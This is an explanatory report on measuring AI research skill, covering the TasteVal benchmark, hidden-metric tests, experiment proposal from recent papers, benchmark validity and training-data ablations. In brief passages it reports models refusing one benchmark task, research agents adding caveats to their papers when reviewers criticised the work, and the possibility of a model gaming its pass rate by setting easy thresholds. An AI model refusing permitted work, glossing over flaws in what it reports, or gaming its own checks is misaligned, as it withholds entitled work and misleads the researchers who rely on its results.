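Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. The tasks include selecting training text, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. In one published example, which they didn't use in the benchmark, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally.

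A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. But the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would train on the same Zulu pages between four and five times. The Researcher then has to choose whether to test the effect of repetition or of spam filtering first. Either could be the better next experiment, and the losses from the first run aren't enough to decide between them.

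For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder and budgets as the models but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task.

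### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach that score / GPU hours the model needed to reach it

Suppose the expert finishes after 40 hours, and the model passed the expert's final score at hour 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model instead finishes with a lower score, one the expert had reached by hour 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. An ordinary average would give 2.1x and make the model look better than the expert, even though the two results cancel out.

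The 2x means half the time on the same chip. Using half as many chips would not count, because faster experiments let a researcher run more of them in sequence and learn from each result before choosing the next, while extra chips only allow more experiments at once.

Comparing a model directly with the expert works poorly when the model is much weaker or much stronger. Every model that never reaches the expert's first score gets the same ratio, and a model that passes the expert's best score gets no credit for how much further it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) is nearest in time, then convert the result into expert units. For example, if a reference is 4 times as efficient as the experts and a model is half as efficient as that reference, the model gets 2x. The conversion adds some uncertainty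 for the newest models because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold across tasks.

The second measure, the performance multiplier, does not account for how much compute an attempt used. It rescales the final score so that a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per attempt | Cancelled per attempt |
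|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
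| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of the experts, and its true multiplier could be from slightly above 1x to more than 4x. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but scoring everyone on the other seven hardly changes their results.

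The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because it sets an average over six attempts against the best of about three experts. The models were also far cheaper, at $282 an attempt for Opus 5.5 against $9,123 for an expert. But the experts had a disadvantage too, because they were new to working through a Coder. The best of them had 5.6 experiments per attempt rejected, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the experts, most rejections were for missing details, and they became much rarer as the experts got used to the format. Rejections used no GPU time, so they probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores.

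### Why the two measures grow at different rates

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Sherburn and Jaffe trust this trend more than any single model's figure, because hard or easy tasks shift all the models' figures together. The faster pace also appears under various changes to the method, including comparing every model directly with the experts. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

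Both can be true because scores improve slowly late in an attempt. If an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, a model that stays 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 at hour 20. Its compute multiplier is 2x, although its final score of 1.05 is only 5% better. The real results have the same pattern. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier nearly tripled, while the performance multiplier rose by 13%.

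Neither measure is wrong. If computing time limits a project, getting the same result in half the time is very valuable. But readers can easily misread "doubling every three months" as meaning that the models' research results get twice as good in that time.

### How the experts and the models worked

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts followed the advice at the start of this section about luck. They measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Because it also packed several training runs into one experiment, it seldom dropped an idea halfway, and it usually cancelled only for bugs. The experts typically changed one thing at a time, and the best of them cancelled about one experiment in nine.

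Surprisingly, models with worse habits do as well as the experts or better. One likely reason is that those habits do little harm on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn chose scoring with little noise, and when they reran 24 experiments nine times each, the typical error from noise was about a fifth of the usual change from one score to the next. A researcher who ignores noise of that size will mostly still be right, at least early on, when the gains are large. Fable 5.1's habits would hurt its results more on a project where noise and gains are about equal.

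The models seem to gain from thinking between experiments. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58x at its lowest effort setting and 1.29x at its highest. In another version, Jaffe and Sherburn required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment was running. Under this rule, it often wrote down a numerical prediction for the result and conditions for stopping the run early. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at the highest setting, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain.

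Predicting results well should help, because an experiment whose outcome is already known is rarely worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same attempt. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and noise alone accounts for at least 0.21. The models have closed about half the gap between the two, but their error has been falling by only about 0.05 a year. So better forecasting probably isn't the main reason for the rapid rise in the compute multiplier, although small gains could add up over two dozen experiments.

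Few of the successful ideas were original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. "Tuned" meant an existing recipe with adjusted settings, "Composed" a new combination of published parts, "Modified" a structural change to a published part, and "Invented" a part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the submissions was Invented, nor was any of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. Most submissions from attempts with a multiplier of 0.5x or more were Composed.

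The models' lack of new methods doesn't show that they can't invent, because the experts didn't invent any either. The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. With only 40 GPU hours, combining known methods well may be the best strategy, and an expert who used the time on a new method would probably have scored worse. The benchmark therefore can't show whether people and models differ in originality.

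In the two-agent design, the Researcher never sees the code, so it might miss something useful. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It got 0.80x, compared with 0.84x when the jobs were split, which is no real difference. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and was slightly more likely to respond to noise in the validation scores.

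### Hiding the metric

In all of these attempts the Researcher could see a validation score that closely tracked the final one. Researchers working on new problems usually have to build their own measure of progress, and it may be a poor one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four tasks. They removed the validation set, the validation scores and the scoring rule, and rewrote the task description so that it still mentioned a hidden score but no longer explained how it worked.

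| Model | Metric visible (95% interval) | Metric hidden (95% interval) | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

Both models lost about half their multiplier or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, because the intervals for the share of the multiplier each model kept just reach 100%. The real loss could also be much larger than half.

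The models had to choose their own measurement, and in almost every attempt they built an evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden test data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the final score badly. Held-out training data only measures how well a model does on similar data, so it's a poor guide if the test data comes from a different source. Opus 5.0 seems to have taken more account of this, though it lost about as large a share of its multiplier as Opus 4.5 did.

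The experts never did the messy versions, so the 0.54x figure compares a model without the metric to a person with it. People might also lose half their efficiency without the metric, or they might lose much less because they are used to working without one. Until someone tests experts on the messy versions, the results show only that the models probably depend on the metric, not whether they depend on it more than experts do. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no sign that progress is slower when the metric is hidden, because the older and newer models fell by similar proportions. But a test of two models on four tasks was unlikely to reveal a difference in the rate of progress.

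Even the messy tasks had a correct score, and the models had information that one existed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no score. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, and had the papers' authors review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

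Many of the failures were in deciding when to stop. *TasteVal* tests this only for single runs, because it makes every Researcher use the full budget. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They treated negative results from small or artificial datasets as real findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

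The main agent in that study was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that came close to the experts in *TasteVal*. It used its time well when it had a score to measure progress, but without one it didn't detect that its work was unfinished. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own approach in mind. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

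### Proposing experiments from a recent paper

Deciding what to try after reading a new paper is a common task that falls between optimizing a fixed metric and pursuing a week-long research question. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, each with its code. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability of passing it, and then ranked the five experiments. Another agent attempted all of them regardless of rank, and three auditor models assessed the results.

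The models proposed 415 experiments. Kanke counted 194 as sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 (about 18% of all proposals) also went beyond the original paper in a way that reviewer models rated as non-obvious. Most experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to propose the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models, both alone and in teams, all began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

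There is only weak evidence that the models can tell which of their five proposed experiments is best. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment they wrote first did about as well, with a difference of only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The models ranked that experiment at the top in 47% of cases, and it was often the most obvious one. Their top choice was also no more likely than a random one to be sound, valuable and new.

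Kanke checked the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while forecasting from the average pass rate on the other papers scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts had some predictive value. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about equally well, so the agent's own literature search and reading of the code hadn't measurably improved its forecasts. This may be partly because each description had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, and so passed on much of what the first agent had learned.

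Kanke's thresholds also show why a single experiment is hard to score. Four of the groups of proposals for one paper tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. Overall, half of the sound experiments that failed their own threshold still gave informative evidence, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. A model could raise its pass rate by proposing safer experiments with easier thresholds, which would make it worse at research.

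Models supplied all the judgments in this study, and there was no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being compared, and they judged the value of each experiment after seeing its result. The ranking also had no consequences, because every experiment ran anyway. An agent that could run only one of its five experiments might choose more carefully. The small gain from ranking is therefore a reason to doubt the models' judgment, but it doesn't prove they lack it.

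### Taste or optimisation

Researchers dispute whether *TasteVal* measures taste at all. David Pfau, a machine learning researcher, objected to its definition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, described the task as metric optimisation.

Much of this depends on what "taste" should cover. *TastyBench* limited it to decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer, and in *TasteVal* the validation score gives the Researcher such a way. By that definition, the eight tasks required taste mainly from whoever designed them. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste more broadly, to include the experiment design and interpretation they measured. But they concede a good part of Hadfield-Menell's point when they say that progress on their tasks seems to come mainly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods.

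The label has already caused confusion. Hall and Myers, introducing their own test in political science, described this work as a claim that AI's ability to "self-direct research" had doubled every three months. But a *TasteVal* Researcher is given the problem and the measure of success, so it doesn't direct its own research. The other tests of taste measure different things. Baig and colleagues scored agreement with experts, and Zhong and colleagues scored resemblance to later papers.

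Even as optimisation, the task takes judgement. A program that tries settings at random can do well with 10,000 attempts, but a *TasteVal* Researcher has time for only a few dozen experiments, so it has to predict which ones are worth running and learn from the failures. The weaker models had the same metric and Coder as Opus 5.5, but o1 mostly adjusted the settings of its first working solution and reached 0.07x. The best explanation for the difference between o1 and Opus 5.5 is that Opus 5.5 was better at choosing and reading experiments, although knowing more published methods is surely part of it.

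So the result shows that leading models can choose experiments about as well as good human experts, and perhaps better, when the feedback is fast and reliable. That matters a lot for the many parts of machine learning where such feedback exists, but it is less clear how far the result extends beyond them. Jaffe and Sherburn say *TasteVal* may overstate what models could do in a leading laboratory, because scoring typically takes under ten minutes, everything fits on one chip, and nobody has to coordinate with a colleague or choose the problem. They also think it may understate what models could do, because they did little to get the best out of the models and spent about a thirtieth as much on them as on the experts.

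Running a standard search program through the same Coder for the same 40 hours would help settle the dispute. The weak submission at the bottom of the performance scale can't serve as this comparison because it involves no search. If the program came close to 1x, Hadfield-Menell's description would be hard to reject. If it stayed near o1, the models would have to be doing something that ordinary optimisation doesn't, whatever we call it.

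## Designing benchmarks and judging training data

Every Researcher in *TasteVal*, human or AI, worked towards a score that somebody else had built. Building such scores is also research. Some researchers design benchmarks, and others spend months trying to raise their models' results on them. Researchers also decide which text a model learns from and which text to hold back for measuring its loss. Everyone who optimises the score inherits any mistake in these decisions.

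Researchers can now compare training datasets largely by the benchmark scores of models trained on them, but they have no equally good score for comparing the benchmarks themselves.

### Building a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon researchers want to know about. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. Construct validity is how well the score supports claims about the phenomenon. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

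To see how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts split up the papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, so current practice may differ from its figures.

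A benchmark designer begins by naming the ability to be measured. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, because the term had many possible meanings or no clear one. The GSM8K paper did better than most, describing both the intended kind of reasoning and the kind of problem that would test it. It also noted that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. Whether a wrong answer caused by misreading the problem counts as a failure of reasoning depends on the definition, and no experiment can settle it. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the two skills separately, which would at least show how much of the score depends on each.

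The designer then needs items. A program could draw a random sample from a list of every problem that calls for the ability, but no such list exists for an ability like reasoning. Only 17% of the papers used any random sampling. About 12% took all their items from datasets chosen for convenience, and another 27% took some of their items from such datasets. This can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

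Scoring rules are easier to check. Four-fifths of the papers relied at least partly on exact matching, which takes little effort and no expert. But exact matching can measure the wrong thing. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, so a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses the mark. A designer can find out how often this happens by grading a few hundred answers by hand and comparing the marks with the program's. Choosing what to reward is harder. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can exploit them and they seldom resemble real use. Free-text answers are more realistic, but they take more effort to grade and usually need a human or AI judge.

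The designer also has to decide how many items to write, and the standard error can guide that choice. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 4 points if their mistakes are unrelated, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which reduces the standard error for one model with the same accuracy to 1.1 points. Only 16% of the papers in the review reported uncertainty or used any statistical test to compare models.

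### Leaving headroom

A benchmark also needs headroom, meaning room for better models to score higher. If every model gets 98%, or every model gets zero, the benchmark can't rank them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for models in early 2024, but they had nearly solved it about a year later. Designers therefore have to forecast how good models will be when the benchmark comes out and for some time after that.

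Harder tasks also cost more. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours apiece requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. That can easily cost more than $1 million, and models may be able to do the tasks before the benchmark is ready.

Designers' choices about difficulty can even affect how fast AI appears to improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, uses the formula

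score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark with a larger α separates models of similar ability more sharply. The S-shaped curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the second model is three units more capable.

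Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that these distances come from the assumed curve, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but new benchmarks separate models over ever narrower ranges of ability. Small improvements would then raise scores a lot, and progress could look steady. The index can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis thinks this is a serious worry because people design and choose benchmarks to separate the current leading models.

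The objection has a limited effect on everyday research. Lewis accepts that scores still mostly rank models in the right order, so a model with a higher score is probably better, and someone choosing between two training recipes often needs to know only which is better. The objection matters more to forecasters who want to know the pace of progress, and it also matters when a team adds up results from several benchmarks, since a 5-point gain on one may be worth much more than a 5-point gain on another.

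### Checking that the score means what it claims

Just over half of the 445 papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and about a third reported how people did on it. Designers can test a benchmark's validity in several ways. A new reasoning test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of existing reasoning tests, and discriminant validity if they agree less with the results of tests of something else, such as vocabulary.

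The second check is hard to pass with language models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, as Lewis notes, so a new reasoning test will probably correlate with existing ones whatever it measures. A hypothetical correlation of 0.9 with another reasoning test is weak evidence that the new test measures reasoning if its correlation with a vocabulary test is 0.85.

A designer often learns more from analyzing models' errors. If models fail GSM8K problems mainly because they add wrongly, the benchmark partly tests arithmetic. GSM8K's creators anticipated this and gave their own model a calculator, but a model tested without one will score lower, and the drop will have little to do with its reasoning. The creators didn't publish an error analysis, but other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used them to guide improvements. Bean and colleagues conclude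 that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as evidence of general logical reasoning, partly because models may have seen its problems, or close copies, in training.

Statistics can also show that a scale is uneven. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human time with difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

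| Step | What a designer can check | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the ability | Whether the parts of the ability get separate scores | What the ability includes |
| Sampling tasks | Wrong answers, duplicates, how the sampling was done | Which tasks belong in the pool |
| Writing the scoring rule | Whether the program's marks match careful hand grading | What deserves a mark |
| Leaving headroom | Today's scores and how much they vary | How good models will be next year |
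| Checking the meaning | Correlations with other tests, types of error | Whether the evidence is enough for the claim |

Experts don't always agree on how well a designer has done these things. In the review, a second expert independently assessed 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two assessments was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, even though the team had written the questions to be as clear as possible.

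Research taste shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The best model was somewhat behind people at predicting an expert's preference in *TASTE*, agents were far behind at anticipating later papers in *IdeaTaste*, and Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of the best experts at saving computing time in *TasteVal*. Part of the difference is due to the models, since those in *IdeaTaste* were much weaker. But Claude Opus 5 was near chance in *TASTE* and roughly matched the experts in *TasteVal*. All of these results could be accurate, because "research taste" refers to several different abilities.

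### Models as benchmark designers

AI systems that could design good evaluations would take over some of this judgment. For a capability update published in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs.

Accounts of the result seem to conflict. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

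Both statements can be true if the bar for competence is lower than usefulness. A design could have clear tasks and a workable scoring rule but measure something METR already knows or doesn't need to know. If the bar was usefulness, the statements are hard to reconcile, unless "borderline" includes designs that METR would still not run. Either way, the models seem to have improved a good deal in a year without producing an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

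Experienced researchers also discard most of their ideas for evaluations, so it is hard to say how bad a result of zero is. The result also depends on METR's own needs, and another organisation might have used some of the designs. Still, METR's staff were reasonable judges, since they build evaluations for a living and would have run these themselves.

Repeating the test for each new model will be slow because an expert must score every design, and the experts' standards may shift between rounds. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank results without measuring the gap between them, so nobody can use a move from one to the other to forecast progress as they would with a doubling time.

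### Turning data quality into a score

For a long time, researchers chose training text by looking at pages and writing rules to remove the bad ones. Now they usually run data ablations. They filter the same collection of text in several ways, train a small model on each version and compare the models on benchmarks they picked beforehand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team makes three versions of a trillion tokens of web text. The first is unfiltered. The second uses simple rules to remove spam and garbled pages, which leaves 600 billion tokens. For the third, a small program rates how much each page resembles a textbook, and the team keeps the top tenth, or 100 billion tokens. The team then trains a separate one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens from each version, with all other settings the same.

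It tests the models on science questions, questions about everyday situations, and a task of filling in missing words. Guessing earns 25% on the first and 50% on the second, so the team rescales each score to make guessing worth 0 and a perfect result worth 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

| Version of the data | Science questions | Everyday situations | Missing words | Average after rescaling |
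|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 28% | 58% | 35% | 18.3 |
| Rules only | 31% | 62% | 40% | 24.0 |
| Most like textbooks | 40% | 57% | 41% | 25.0 |

The textbook-like version gets rescaled scores of 20, 14 and 41, which average 25.0. If scores from repeated runs on the same version have a standard deviation of 0.3, the textbook-like version's one-point lead over the rules-only version is probably real. The team set the rule in advance, a machine did the scoring, and the comparison took a few days, so the score meets at least the first three conditions for scored work.

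*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a public contest. It supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text, fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 evaluation tasks. Entrants could change only the data. In the team's own experiments, the best filter was a simple classifier that scored pages by how closely they resembled example answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team kept the highest-scoring tenth of pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset got 64% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B got 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

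*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, tested each step of its preparation by training small models. One result contradicted the common belief that removing more duplicates is always better. The team had 96 snapshots of the web and removed any page that also appeared in another snapshot, but this hardly improved the models. In one of the oldest snapshots, it discarded about 90% of the text, and a model trained on the discarded text did better than one trained on what was left. This result led the team to look at the remaining text, which included a lot of advertising and lists of keywords. Useful pages tend to stay online and turn up in later snapshots, so many of them had been removed as duplicates.

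### Human ratings of text

People can't reliably tell good training text by reading it, which is one reason teams need so many training runs. Li and colleagues had people rate a sample of web pages and checked how well various filters agreed with them. Filters that agreed more closely with the people did not reliably produce better models, and they concluded that human ratings have only limited value in identifying good training text. The success of their best filter also supports this conclusion. It looked for pages like the Reddit explanations and example answers, and it worked better than filters that looked for pages like Wikipedia, which many researchers had treated as a model of quality, or like the other conventional choices.

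Here a score beat expert judgment, with some reservations. Benchmarks were used to measure which text was good, so a rater who valued something the benchmarks don't test was counted as wrong. The raters also saw pages one at a time, although a page's value depends on what else is in the collection, since a model learns less from the tenth excellent introduction to photosynthesis than from the first.

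Human judgment was more useful for deciding what to look for. To make a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model follow written instructions to grade over 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier on those grades and used it to filter all of FineWeb. This raised a small model's MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. People chose educational value as the criterion and wrote the instructions, and the training runs showed that this helped, at least on tests that resemble school exams.

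### What the data score leaves open

The result of a data ablation depends on which benchmarks the team picks and how much weight each one gets. In the invented example, the textbook-like version won because all three benchmarks counted equally. If everyday situations count twice as much, the rules-only version wins by 24.0 to about 22.3. No training run can determine those weights, because they depend on what the model is for. Penedo and colleagues faced a similar choice with FineWeb-Edu and settled on a filtering threshold of 3 out of 5 as a compromise. Stricter filtering improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly worsened them on two tests of everyday common sense.

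Results with small models also may not hold for large ones. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 25 different datasets. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that was better for a 150-million-parameter model was also better for a one-billion-parameter model. That makes small runs very useful, since they take a tiny fraction of the compute. But 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 comparisons came out wrong, probably most of them between datasets of similar quality. A good team cares most about those comparisons, because it has already discarded the bad options. One billion parameters is also far below the size of leading models, and only large companies can afford to check whether the 80% holds there.

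Sometimes the reason for a reversal is predictable. The textbook-like version in the example has 100 billion tokens, so a run of 20 billion never repeats a page. A full-size run of 2 trillion tokens would go through that version 20 times, but the rules-only version just over three times. A model learns less from each repeat, so the version that wins the small test could easily lose the large one. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) made this point about real datasets in *Nemotron-CC*, noting that filtering as strict as that of DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu removes about 90% of the text and leaves too little for the longest training runs. They combined several classifiers and had language models rephrase some of the text to build a dataset with four times as many unique tokens of original text as DataComp-LM's. Models trained on the two datasets did equally well on MMLU.

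Some effects of a filter don't appear in the score because no benchmark covers them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a copy of the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter tended to rate articles higher if they came from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its ratings also didn't correspond to the factual accuracy of news or to literary prizes. A team that looked only at the average of three benchmarks would see none of this, and it could write a new benchmark for the problem only after someone had noticed it.

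### From data to benchmarks to people

A dataset's score therefore depends on benchmarks, which depend on people's views about which abilities matter and what counts as evidence of them. Adding more layers of measurement does not remove the need to trust someone's judgment on these questions.

That may not matter much if the top layer involves few decisions. Li and colleagues put together one set of 53 tasks and used it for more than 400 experiments. If ten experts had each spent a week choosing the tasks, or 400 hours in all, that would be about an hour of expert judgment per experiment, and less as other teams reuse the tasks. On this view, a small group of people could supply all the judgment that a very large automated research effort needs.

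Errors in the few decisions about benchmarks don't cancel out. If 400 researchers each judge one dataset by eye, some will overrate textbook-like pages and others will underrate them. But when 400 experiments all use a set of benchmarks that overrates those pages, their results are all biased in the same direction, and running 4,000 more won't reveal the mistake. Somebody also has to design or choose a new benchmark once models have nearly solved the old one or developers have spent a year optimising for it, and this happens sooner when research is faster.

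Teams can automate part of choosing benchmarks. For their ablations, Penedo and colleagues picked benchmarks on which repeated runs gave similar scores, scores rose steadily during training, and small models did better than guessing. A program could apply all three tests. The tests identify benchmarks that give a clear signal at small scale, but those benchmarks may not measure anything important. A benchmark for an ability that appears only in large models, such as carrying out a week-long project, would fail the third test, so a team that relied on these tests alone would choose its data without regard to that ability.

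## Interpreting anomalous results

Even a good benchmark and clean data can produce strange results. Whether a result is an anomaly depends on what the researcher expected. A score of 71% is anomalous if the researcher expected 50%, but not if they expected 70%. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, gives an example from robotics. A trained robot policy never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, but the records listed every episode as completed normally, and the system carried on. It had no model of a successful episode to compare the results with.

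An anomaly may be noise, meaning that another run would not repeat it. It may come from a bug, such as a coding error or test questions that leaked into the training data. It may be an artefact of the metric, meaning that the score changed but the ability it is supposed to measure did not. Or it may be a real effect that nobody knew about.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a team adds chess games to a small model's training text and expects no effect on arithmetic. In many earlier runs without chess, the model averaged 40% on an arithmetic test, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. The run with chess scores 43%.

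The team gives noise a 60% chance of being the explanation, because it looked at twenty benchmarks and a gap of two standard deviations on one of them isn't rare. It gives a bug 20%, since the chess files came from a website that also hosts maths puzzles. It gives an artefact 12%, because chess notation is terse and may have taught the model to give short answers, which the scoring program reads more reliably. The remaining 8% is for a real effect, such as chess teaching the model to calculate step by step.

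The team then repeats the run with a new seed. If the first result was noise, the chance of scoring 42% or more is about 9%. Under the other three explanations, the true average is now around 43%, so the chance is about 75%. To update, the team multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of the observed result under that explanation, then rescales so that the four add up to 100%.

| Reading | After the first run | After a repeat of 42% or more | After a repeat below 42% |
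|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60% | 15% | 85% |
| Bug | 20% | 42% | 8% |
| Artefact of the metric | 12% | 25% | 5% |
| Real effect | 8% | 17% | 3% |

If a repeat run also scores high, the probability of a real effect doubles, but a bug becomes the most likely explanation. Running more seeds after that won't help much, because leaked questions and terse answers would raise the score every time, just as a real effect would. The team needs different checks, such as searching the chess files for test questions, marking the answers by hand and trying a second arithmetic test.

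Suppose those checks cost $20,000, mostly in salaries, and a real effect would be worth $150,000. They are worth doing if the probability of a real effect is above 20/150, or 13%. At 8% the team should drop the matter, and at 17% it should go ahead. The repeat costs $500 and has a 35% chance of leading to checks that bring in about $5,400 more than they cost on average. It is therefore worth about $1,900, and the team should run it. (This leaves out the value of finding a bug, which can be large if the same fault affects other people's runs.)

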